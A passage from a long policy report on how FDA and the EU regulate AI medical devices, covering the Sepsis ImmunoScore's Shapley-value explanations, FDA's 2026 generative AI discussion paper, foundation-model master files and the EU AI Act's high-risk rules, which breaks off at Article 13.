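Evans and Ossorio's point about intent suggests that FDA could also use such evidence. If a developer's screen lists breast density as the main factor, and an experiment on the model shows that density had no effect on the recommendations, FDA could argue that the software cannot let doctors review the real basis for its recommendations. But FDA would need access to the model to run the experiment, and exempt software reaches the market without FDA review.

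Evans and Ossorio regard it as off-label use when busy doctors simply follow the recommendations of a program that escaped regulation on the promise that doctors would review them. Such use is legal, but liability for any injury generally falls on the doctor, not the manufacturer.

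## An authorised sepsis device and what its filing explains

The public rarely sees how the developers of exempt software planned to explain it, but the public record is better for software regulated as a device. One example is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a program from the US company Prenosis that estimates whether a hospital patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early antibiotics can improve the outcome. FDA treats software for such an urgent decision as a device.

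FDA (2024) authorised the program on 2 April 2024 through the De Novo process, a route to market for devices with no existing equivalent. The order put the program in class II and set special controls that later devices of the same type must also meet. The program was the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis that FDA authorised. *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (MedCity News, 2026) reports that Bayesian Health received the first clearance for continuous AI monitoring of sepsis in May 2026, and that many sepsis tools have operated as decision support without any FDA review.

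### How the score works and how accurate it is

Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces FDA's decision summary, the agency's public account of the evidence it reviewed. The program reads up to 22 values from the patient's record: age, six vital signs and 15 blood tests. It needs 12 of them to produce a score and can estimate any of the other ten that are missing. A clinician orders the score once, like a lab test, for an adult whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture.

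The model is a random forest, which averages the risk estimates of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. Each tree reaches its estimate through a series of questions about the patient, such as whether the breathing rate is above some number. The developer trained each tree on a different random sample of patients. A final step adjusts the average to give a score from 0 to 100, and fixed thresholds at 12.2, 30.6 and 87.2 divide the scores into low, medium, high and very high risk.

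*The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* explains that Prenosis deliberately excluded doctors' impressions and treatments from the model's inputs. A model that could see an order for strong antibiotics might score well just by copying the doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Excluding this information rules out that kind of shortcut without anyone having to look inside the model.

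The developers trained the model on 2,366 patients from three hospitals in Illinois and Missouri. They validated it on 746 patients from hospitals in Boston, Chicago and Royal Oak, Michigan. Three physicians reviewed each patient's chart without seeing the score and judged whether an infection had caused organ damage. Measured against the majority's verdict, the score had an AUROC of 0.81, above the target of 0.75. This means that if you randomly pick one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis has the higher score about 81% of the time.

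| Risk category | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 | 3.0% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 | 12.7% |
| High | 276 | 101 | 36.6% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 | 69.7% |

These categories contain 698 patients. The other 48 presumably lacked a measurement the program requires. The FDA was concerned about the seven patients with sepsis in the low category, because a falsely reassuring score could delay treatment. None of the seven died in hospital, and one went to intensive care within 24 hours.

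*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) reports the same 0.81 for the 698 patients, and 0.80 for a separate group from two of the training hospitals. Many of the researchers worked on the device, but the close agreement between results from the training hospitals and the new ones is encouraging.

FDA's summary describes the three validation hospitals as independent of the sites used for training and tuning, but its table of tuning patients includes 180 from two of them, in Chicago and Royal Oak. Only the Boston hospital was new. The developers locked the model before validating it, and the 180 may not be the same people as the validation patients, so the overlap may have made little difference. Still, FDA found this kind of detail missing from the mammogram tool's label.

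### What the clinician sees

The sample screen in the filing shows a score of 92, in the very high category. A list below the score shows the measurements that raised it, with red bars for how much each contributed. These measurements include a breathing rate of 63 a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77 and a high level of procalcitonin, a protein that rises in bacterial infections. Measurements that lowered the score have green bars. The screen also shows that the patient's albumin result was unavailable, and it links to an explanation of how Prenosis developed and validated the program.

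The note about albumin could matter a lot, because a simulation by Prenosis suggests that missing results can make a patient look safer. Prenosis replaced all ten optional measurements with estimates for 305 patients with complete data. The risk category stayed the same for 222 of them, rose for seven and fell for 76, including six who dropped from high to low. This was an extreme test, since real patients had at most seven values missing.

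The bars come from Shapley values. To work out one input's contribution, the method compares the model's score with and without that input, for every combination of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, a study of a different set of sepsis models, gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

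$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a combination that leaves out input $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. $v(S)$ is the model's average score when only the inputs in $S$ are known. One common way to calculate it is to fill in the other inputs with values from training patients and average the resulting scores. The exclamation marks are factorials, so $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$. By convention, $0! = 1$.

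Suppose a simplified model uses only breathing rate and procalcitonin. Its average score is 20. For a certain patient it gives 35 if it knows only the breathing rate, 40 if it knows only the procalcitonin, and 70 if it knows both. With two inputs, each weight in the formula is one half:

$$\phi_{\text{breathing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(35 - 20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(70 - 40) = 22.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{procalcitonin}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(40 - 20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(70 - 35) = 27.5$$

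The two contributions add up to 50, which is the difference between the patient's score and the average. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

Twenty-two inputs have about 4.2 million combinations, so the ImmunoScore estimates the values from 100 rounds of random sampling. It uses the same random numbers every time, so the same patient data always produce the same bars, but this doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

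### What the bars leave out

In the two-input example, the breathing rate alone adds 15 points and procalcitonin alone adds 20, but together they add 50. The extra 15 points appear only when both are abnormal, and the formula gives half of them to each. A second model that adds 22.5 points for this breathing rate and 27.5 for this procalcitonin level, each regardless of the other, would give the patient the same score and the same bars.

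The difference matters if the doctor suspects that the lab mixed up the procalcitonin sample. Subtracting the procalcitonin bar from the score leaves 42.5. Without the test, the second model would give that score, but the first would give 35. The doctor cannot tell from the bars which kind of model produced them.

More generally, the formula uses only the model's outputs, so two models that always give the same outputs will have the same Shapley values, even if they reach those outputs by quite different steps. The developer of a random forest could print its steps by listing every question that every tree applied to the patient. If each tree used eight questions, the printout would have 8,000 answers. It would be an exact causal account, like the steps that Swartout's digitalis program could print, but too long for any doctor to use. Prenosis had no reason to use sparse autoencoders or similar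 tools, because they work on layers of activations and a random forest has none.

Inputs that rise and fall together cause another problem. Suppose a patient's systolic and diastolic blood pressure (the higher and lower numbers in a reading) always change together, and that low pressure should add 30 points. One model might use only the systolic number and give it a bar of 30. Another might use both numbers and give each a bar of 15. Both models would give every real patient the same score, but a breathing rate worth 20 points would come second on one screen and first on the other.

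The decision summary from Innolitics suggests that this could affect the ImmunoScore. It ranks the inputs by the total size of their Shapley values across the validation patients. Procalcitonin is first at 26.8, systolic pressure fourth at 22.1 and diastolic pressure seventh at 15.9. Together the two pressures could total as much as 38.0, which would put blood pressure first. The combined figure may be lower, because the two sometimes push the score in opposite directions. *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, a study of liver abscesses, took similar overlaps into account, such as that between diabetes and age, when interpreting its own ranking.

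Filling in inputs from other patients can also produce combinations of values that no real patient could have. The patient on the sample screen has a systolic pressure of 77. If the software combines this with another patient's diastolic pressure of 85, the diastolic pressure is higher than the systolic. The forest will still score this impossible combination, and the score can affect the bars.

FDA's summary describes the bars as "only intended to explain the risk score calculation in the algorithm". They don't indicate a measurement's biological significance or how much weight a clinician should give it. So FDA treats the bars as a partial causal account and keeps them separate from the clinical grounds, which come from the validation study and the choice of inputs. Prenosis took the inputs from the definition of sepsis, published research and well-known signs that a patient may deteriorate.

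The sample screen shows why the warning is needed. It lists a white blood cell count of 11.5 among the measurements that lowered the score, although that count is slightly above the usual adult range and might by itself suggest infection. This may be because the model's average comes from patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, many of whom probably had higher counts. A green bar would then mean that the result is less worrying than usual for that group, and a doctor who took it as evidence against infection would be misreading it.

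The score is also easy to misread as a percentage chance of sepsis. About 70% of the validation patients in the category that includes a score of 92 had sepsis, as did 41% of those who scored between 50 and 67. The bars divide up the score, so they don't measure percentage points of actual risk.

### How Prenosis tested the explanation

Prenosis tested whether small measurement errors would change the Shapley values. It made 200 copies of each validation patient's data, added random errors of a realistic size and recalculated the values. The ten most important inputs scored above 0.90 on a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect. The rest scored above 0.75, except for temperature, which missed that target but stayed above 0.50. FDA's summary attributes this to the large temperature errors in the simulation.

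The summary concludes that the values are "adequately reproducible and correct", but the test only supports the claim that they are reproducible. A method that always gave too much credit to procalcitonin would also pass. To check correctness, Prenosis could have compared the estimates from 100 random rounds with much longer calculations for a sample of patients.

It also tested the screen on 30 clinicians, half of them nurses and the rest physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. They had at least 30 minutes of training, and at least a day later they viewed result screens over a video call and answered questions, with the user manual available. Everyone scored above the 90% pass mark. The critical tasks included reading the risk category and knowing what to do when the program gave no result. The clinicians also had to understand the Shapley values and say whether they were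 useful, but the filing didn't class either task as critical.

Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, give more detail on what may be the same group of clinicians. The participants interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the screen that showed them. In every assessment, they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result. Several of the researchers had also worked on the device's validation study.

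These results show that clinicians can learn to read the bars quickly, but not that the bars improve treatment decisions or that clinicians who see them can tell when a score is wrong. The reported improvement in understanding is also hard to interpret, because nobody tested what the participants thought the algorithm was doing. They could have read every bar correctly without knowing that the score came from a thousand trees or that credit for the score might be split between two related inputs.

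Clinicians without training may find the bars harder to understand. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular health professionals, most of whom found the Shapley display intuitive after a short explanation, though one admitted not knowing what a Shapley value was. Some wanted the display to include normal ranges, which would have put clinical information next to the explanation of the model. Many also liked that the explanations matched their own experience. That preference is reasonable, but a model can use an input that clinicians don't expect, and they would then like an accurate explanation less.

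### What the special controls require

In its order, FDA identifies overreliance and misinterpretation as risks of this type of device. It aims to reduce them through human factors testing, labelling and requirements for what the screen shows.

Human factors testing must show that users can "safely and correctly use the device and interpret the results". The developer could satisfy this with a screen that showed only a score and a category, as long as clinicians understood what they meant, and wouldn't have to explain how the device computed them.

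Most of the labelling requirements concern clinical grounds. The developer must summarise the data behind the program, including the hospitals and the patients' age, sex, race and condition. It must report the validation results and identify groups for whom the program may perform differently. The label must also warn clinicians not to use the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis, and describe situations in which the program may perform worse than expected.

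The labelling must include a "detailed description of the device inputs and outputs and how to interpret outputs", but not an explanation of how the device computes the outputs from the inputs. The screen must come with this description and the summaries of data and results. The order does not require a developer to display Shapley values, but a developer that chooses to do so must describe them and test them on users, as with other outputs.

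Other controls require tests of how the output responds to input errors and missing values, and whether actual risk rises with the score. None of these tests requires examining how the model computes the score. The requirement for software verification, validation and hazard analysis does give FDA's reviewers technical documents, and Prenosis supplied one on the design of its algorithm. Such a document could include an account of the computation, but clinicians wouldn't see it, and the order doesn't specify how detailed it should be.

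So Prenosis explained more than the order requires and provided the kinds of information that the mammogram tool lacked. A less urgent program with the same quality of explanation might have a good case under Criterion 4. FDA authorised the ImmunoScore mainly on evidence that its scores predict sepsis, and the explanation is an addition to the device.

### How many FDA summaries document explainability

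The ImmunoScore's filing contains an unusual amount about explanation. For *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) downloaded 1,105 public FDA summaries for AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and used a script to search them for terms such as "interpretability", "bias" and "robustness". Seven researchers then checked whether each mention amounted to real evidence, and also looked at summaries in which the script had found nothing. They assessed six qualities, including explainability, from an international guideline on trustworthy medical AI.

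The researchers excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries for lack of relevant evidence. Only 18 summaries documented explainability, which is 3.5% of the remaining 519 and 1.6% of the full set. More than half of the 519 had evidence of robustness, such as tests of whether results were repeatable. The share documenting explainability never exceeded 5.5% in any year, and in 2023 it was zero.

These figures may overstate how often the devices explain their outputs. Most of the 18 summaries described general visualisations, saliency maps (which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output) or highlighted regions. A highlighted region might show only where the program found a suspected tumour, not what made it suspicious. The figures could also be too low, because the review covers only public summaries. A developer may have given FDA a fuller explanation in confidence, or built one into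 the product without mentioning it in the summary.

No known public FDA filing relies on evidence from circuits, and the methods Salih and colleagues describe don't include sparse features or probes. A developer who submitted such evidence would probably be the first to do so publicly. FDA's sepsis order wouldn't prevent such a submission, but the developer would still need the clinical study, labelling and user testing.

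### Software that flags possible heart conditions

A more recent classification covers devices for which Shapley values would be less helpful. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a list of updates from its device centre, includes a Federal Register notice of 10 September 2026 on "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". The category predates the notice, since Innolitics' *Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* already included FDA's definition in January. Such software uses measurements from routine care, such as a heart tracing, to suggest that a patient may have a particular heart condition and needs further tests.

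Like the sepsis software, this type of device is in class II with special controls. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* gives the example of Viz HCM, which analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The user can see the ECG alongside the program's result. The program isn't intended to rule out the disease or replace a full evaluation, much as the ImmunoScore isn't meant to be the sole basis for a diagnosis.

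The outputs are used differently, however. The ImmunoScore helps a clinician judge a patient's risk over the next 24 hours, possibly before any other test gives a definite answer. Heart notification software only suggests a referral or another test, and under FDA's definition its output is not of diagnostic quality. A cardiologist can follow up a flag from Viz HCM with an ultrasound scan of the heart, which shows the thickness of the muscle directly. The scan provides clinical grounds for a diagnosis even if nobody can explain the flag.

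The flag would be harder to explain than a sepsis score. The ImmunoScore's inputs already have names that doctors use, so a bar beside "procalcitonin" makes sense to them. A ten-second ECG with 12 leads, recorded at 500 samples a second, contains 60,000 voltage readings, and a Shapley value for a single reading would mean nothing to a cardiologist. The developer could group the readings by heartbeat or by part of the wave, but the explanation would then depend on the grouping and still wouldn't show which property of the wave the model had used. If the model were a neural network, evidence from its internal features might help identify that property, provided interventions confirmed that the features affected the result.

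## FDA's 2026 proposal to test generative AI devices as clinicians are tested

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper that considers testing medical devices with generative AI (AI that produces new content, such as text or images) much as doctors are tested. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so medicine also relies on supervised practice and later reassessment. Programs built on language models present a similar problem. The sepsis program reads 22 values and returns a score, but a language model program can take any text a user types and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Its developer can test only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations.

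FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper written to collect comments, not guidance or policy. It leaves open whether its ideas would require new legal powers. Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal policy could take years, as it did after FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices. However, FDA accepted the first plans for pre-approved software changes in 2020, years before Congress authorised them. Developers might therefore encounter some of the new ideas in a review before they appear in any guidance.

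### Where a device falls on the risk grid

FDA would place each device function on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts. It runs from information that doesn't point to a particular action (such as a cardiovascular risk score) to information that directs action (such as telling someone to go to the emergency department), then to functions that act under a clinician's supervision, and finally to functions that act alone. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

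Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives FDA's examples of how device functions rank by risk. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice about chest pain or insulin doses ranks high even though the device only supplies information. A device that prescribed antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. FDA would expect more evidence for the riskier functions.

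*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Suppose a device makes a harmful recommendation in 10 out of 1,000 cases. If a clinician reviews every case and catches four out of five errors, two patients get the harmful treatment, compared with ten if the device acts alone.

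That calculation depends on the reviewer's ability to spot a mistake, which FDA is also considering. Patients may be less able to do this than doctors, and generalists less able than specialists. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) mentions measurement and signal-processing functions, whose users may be unable to tell whether the output is correct. FDA would consider an instruction just as directive even if it added "talk to your doctor."

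According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA notes the similarity to Criterion 4, under which a professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation. But here FDA is asking whether the user knows enough medicine to evaluate the output. For that, the user mostly needs clinical reasons, and a causal account of the computation would rarely help a patient decide whether advice about chest pain is sound.

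### The ten benchmarking elements

Before release, the device would go through benchmarking, which means running it on many standard test cases outside patient care. FDA lists ten elements, and which ones are used would depend on the device's intended use and risk.

| Area | Element | Examples of what testers would check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates; whether it sends too few or too many people for care |
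| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Resistance to manipulative prompts and gradual drift; needless refusals also count as failures |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
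| Clinical proficiency | Calculations and measurements | Doses for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, coercive wording, automation bias |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording, reordered inputs, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
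| Agents | Multi-step work | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

The last element applies only to devices that plan and carry out several steps themselves. In every case, the tests would cover the finished device, not the general-purpose foundation model it is built on. The law firm WSGR explains that prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails and the user interface can change how the device performs. Developers would set the pass marks in advance, and graders would have to be independent of both the device's developer and the foundation model's developer. A language model could serve as a grader under the same conditions.

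All ten elements concern behaviour, so testers can check them by giving the device inputs and grading what it does, without access to its weights or activations. The accounts by Innolitics, Arnold & Porter, WSGR and Covington mention no requirement to explain how the model computed an answer, and no request for reasoning traces, the text some models write while working towards an answer. Testers could grade a rationale for medical accuracy or clear communication, but they would not have to check that it reflected how the model reached its answer.

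The language model in the earlier example ranked home dialysis first because of a note about a long drive, while its screen listed the guideline criteria that the patient met. It could score well on medical knowledge and communication. Testers who reworded the note would probably see the same recommendation and mark the device as consistent. They could find the real cause by deleting the note and rerunning the case, but they would first have to suspect the note.

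The tests would also apply only to devices, so a program for doctors that qualified for the exemption could use generative AI without undergoing them. MedTech Dive reports that most generative AI tools in healthcare currently avoid device regulation, so Criterion 4 may matter more to many developers than the ten elements.

### Confidence and deferral

Calibration is the element where internal evidence has the clearest practical use. A device is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it states 90% confidence in 200 answers, of which 150 are right, and 60% confidence in another 100, of which 58 are right. Its actual accuracy is 75% in the first group and 58% in the second. A common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the two gaps according to the number of answers:

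$$\tfrac{200}{300}\,|0.75 - 0.90| + \tfrac{100}{300}\,|0.58 - 0.60| \approx 0.107$$

Testers can calculate from the answers alone that the device is overconfident by about 11 percentage points on average. To reduce this error, the developer might train a probe on the device's activations to estimate the probability that an answer is wrong, and have the device refer the case to a clinician when that probability is high. The probe would then be part of the device, and FDA could judge it by whether the device refers the right cases, without deciding what the activations mean.

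Internal evidence could also reveal that a device defers for a bad reason. If all the difficult test cases came from one textbook, the model might have learned to defer on any case written in that book's style. Suppressing the features that respond to the style would test this, but rewriting the cases in a different style would be easier and would require no access to the model's internals.

### Confirmation in clinical settings

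Benchmarks may miss problems that appear when real people use a device, so FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the device on inputs from real patients, with synthetic data where real data are scarce.
2. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic, but its recorded outputs don't affect care.
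3. Trained actors play standardised patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from it.
5. A prospective study follows patients as the device is used in their care, sometimes in a randomised trial.

FDA wouldn't require a prospective study for every device. Where a question has no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. It also asks how large the samples should be, which is hard to decide when dangerous errors are rare. A device that makes dangerous errors in 1% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 300 independent conversations ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 independent conversations without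 a dangerous error.

A circuit diagram wouldn't remove the need for those conversations, because a circuit that operates on one prompt may not operate on the next. But the diagram could help testers choose better cases. If researchers found that a model's insulin advice depended on a feature that also responded to the patient's accent, a few hundred conversations testing for that problem might reveal more than thousands of random ones.

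WSGR notes that FDA might test the clinician and the AI together for some devices. Explanations would then count if they helped clinicians make better decisions. But an explanation could improve the team's results without being faithful to the model's reasoning, for example by reminding the clinician of a guideline that the model hadn't used.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce criticises the comparison with clinicians. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants tests of the particular tasks a device is meant to perform. Passing an exam is weaker evidence of ability for a model than for a doctor if the model saw the questions in training, and FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks carry this risk. One remedy it raises is for independent organisations to keep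 the test sets secret.

Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. She argues that FDA did not first address how a developer should specify what a generative device must do when its outputs vary. Without such a specification, it is hard to say what counts as a pass.

### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

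FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the developer monitors it more closely after release. The developer might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and check whether performance declines as patients, data or the model change (drift). FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

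Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before release covers one version of the device and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Developers would also pay for more of the evidence after they start earning revenue. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it helps companies build and submit such devices, and it proposed a similar trade to FDA in 2024.

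The argument about unforeseen failures is a good one, but monitoring finds them only after they have reached patients, and sampling can miss them. Suppose a device has 100,000 conversations in a year and gives dangerous advice in 20 of them. If clinicians review a random 1%, they have about an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20. A probe, if it worked, could be one way to improve that chance by directing clinicians to suspicious conversations.

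Lenz doubts that FDA will go far in this direction. FDA's guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. MedTech Dive reports that in comments on an earlier FDA request about AI devices, healthcare providers said manufacturers should do the monitoring, while one industry group said that models that don't change on their own might not need it.

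### When another company changes the model

Many device makers will rent their foundation model from another company, which may update it without asking them. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA is concerned these device makers have limited visibility into the model. FDA asks how device makers could detect an update that affects safety. Innolitics suggested rerunning a fixed set of tests every night.

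The developer should compare individual answers as well as total scores. Suppose a device gets 920 of 1,000 test questions right on Monday and 910 on Tuesday. That one-percentage-point drop might look like ordinary variation even if 40 answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, in which case 70 patients in a thousand might get different advice. The developer would need repeated runs on both days to separate a real change from the model's usual randomness.

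Anyone with access to the model could easily detect any change by comparing the weight files. Internal evidence would be more useful for finding out what the update did. For instance, a researcher could suppress the features that represent kidney function in the old and new versions. If this changes the recommended dose only in the old version, the new version may no longer use kidney function, or may represent it somewhere else. Either possibility would justify more dosing tests for patients with kidney disease, even if the benchmark score had stayed the same.

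A company that can access the model only through the vendor's online service cannot run that experiment, so someone else would have to supply the internal evidence. The company can still ask for a contract that requires advance notice of updates, pay to stay on a fixed version, and keep testing the device's behaviour.

### A confidential file on the foundation model

Such evidence could reach FDA through a file the agency suggests. The developer of a foundation model could voluntarily give FDA a "Foundation Model Device Master File", and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the developer's permission. MedTech Dive reports that the file has been compared to the confidential files that makers of drug ingredients already give FDA. The agency could consult one description of the model, and device makers would not each have to supply information they may not have.

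FDA's list of contents for the file includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, benchmark results for different groups, guardrails, commitments to announce updates, and the availability of audit logs. Innolitics' account of the list doesn't mention circuits, features or probes. A model developer could presumably add them, since the file is voluntary and FDA is still asking what would make it useful.

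The vendor that holds the model's weights is the obvious party to produce internal evidence, because it could run the interventions itself and describe the results without handing over the model. But it has a commercial reason to choose flattering experiments, and it may not know how a device maker has configured the model. An internal feature for kidney function that affects doses under the vendor's test prompt might have no effect once the device adds long instructions and a retrieved guideline. The vendor would need to run the experiments with the device's own prompts and documents, which the device maker may also consider confidential.

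An independent laboratory could receive temporary access from both companies and run the complete device on the vendor's computers. FDA hasn't proposed this kind of experiment, but it does ask whether qualified third parties could carry out parts of the competency assessment. The device maker could instead build on a model whose weights are public, which would let it run the interventions itself and control when the model changes.

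Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a master file would not authorise a model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its device safe and effective. The file would do little to help a doctor review a recommendation, because the doctor wouldn't see it. A developer seeking the exemption would need to put any relevant information on the screen or in the label.

FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A vendor that sells mostly to other industries might decide that medical customers don't justify the effort. Innolitics thinks vendors could use the files to attract device makers, which seems plausible for vendors that want medical customers.

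### UpDoc and decisions made by fixed rules

A developer can avoid having to explain a language model's decision by having something else make it. On 23 December 2025, FDA cleared a device from UpDoc (K253281) through the 510(k) process, in which a developer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. According to Innolitics, a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decision, with a clinician supervising.

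Under a made-up protocol, an insulin program raises the daily dose by 2 units if the average of three morning glucose readings is above 130, and lowers it by 4 units if any reading is below 70. A patient on 20 units reports readings of 150, 165 and 155. The average is about 157, so the program recommends 22 units. A clinician who sees the readings and the rule can repeat the calculation in seconds.

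This design makes the basis of the dose reviewable, as with the kidney-failure program that runs guideline rules. Because the language model doesn't set the dose, nobody needs to look for a dosing circuit inside it.

The model can still pass the wrong facts to the protocol. If the patient's second reading was 65 but the model recorded it as 165, the program would recommend 22 units instead of the correct 16. The clinician would see a correct calculation based on a false reading. A recording or transcript of the conversation would expose the mistake more easily than the model's activations, so the developer should keep one and show the clinician where each reading came from.

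The design also limits what the program can take into account. If the patient mentions starting a steroid, which can raise blood sugar, the protocol can't use that information unless steroids are one of its inputs. A developer could let the language model override the protocol in such cases, but then the clinician would again need to know why the model did so.

UpDoc's clearance seems to conflict with press statements that no marketed device uses generative AI. Statements from before December 2025 may be out of date. Later ones could still be right if they refer only to devices in which the generative model makes the medical decision, or if UpDoc's device isn't yet on sale. Clearance permits sales but doesn't show that they have begun. MedTech Dive reports more cautiously that most of the more than 1,000 AI devices FDA has authorised don't use generative AI.

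### Disputes over responsibility and disclosure

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber supports using two axes but says FDA hasn't given developers or its own reviewers a consistent way to place a device on them. It wants worked examples and worries that small differences in wording could lead to very different requirements. It also asks FDA to decide whether a program is a device at all, including under the decision support exemption, before placing it on the axes.

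ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, also supports the axes. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports the group's argument that FDA should compare a device with the care a patient would realistically get without it, which in some rural areas could mean a six-month wait or no care. This is a reasonable way to measure benefit, but it weakens the case for relying on a doctor's review as a safeguard. Where no doctor is available, no professional can check the device's explanation, however good it is, so most of the protection has to come from the device's accuracy.

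Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the companies are best placed to evaluate what they make. ATA Action also calls for manufacturer accountability. This accountability would depart from the usual position for exempt software, in which liability generally falls on the doctor who follows a bad recommendation (Evans and Ossorio). DHInsights adds that nobody has settled how a test against the average clinician would fit with liability when the device harms someone.

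The company that makes a device may not understand the model inside it. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* highlights transparency and responsibility when a device maker doesn't control its foundation model. A confidential master file would only partly help, because the model's vendor could send it to FDA without showing it to the device maker. The device maker would then be responsible for a component that FDA knew more about than it did. To avoid that, it would have to negotiate access to the vendor's test results or choose a model it could examine itself.

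## What the EU AI Act and US health-record rules make developers disclose

FDA's master file for foundation models would be voluntary, and developers can depart from the disclosures FDA recommends for decision support. The European Union's AI Act is binding. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, at a time when regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The United States also has binding disclosure rules for some predictive tools, but they come from the certification of health-record software, and the government has proposed removing them.

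### How a medical device becomes a high-risk AI system

Most of the Act's duties on developers apply only to "high-risk" systems. Joint EU guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), explains which medical devices count as high-risk. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary, the AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale.

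Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), manufacturers can self-certify most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class. Software that supplies information for diagnosing or treating patients normally belongs in class IIa or higher and must be assessed by a notified body. The mammogram follow-up tool from FDA's guidance would therefore need that assessment, which would make it high-risk under the AI Act. A better explanation couldn't change that, because the MDR has no exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review. Hogan Lovells notes that being high-risk under the AI Act doesn't move a device into a higher MDR class.

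An AI feature inside a larger device is harder to classify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, does not treat a feature as a safety component if it serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health. In an infusion pump, AI that detects air bubbles in the line would be a safety component, but AI that rearranges the menus would be one only if it could lead a nurse to set a dangerous dose.

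### Article 13 and the meaning of "interpret"

Article 13 applies to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers, usually hospitals or clinics, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

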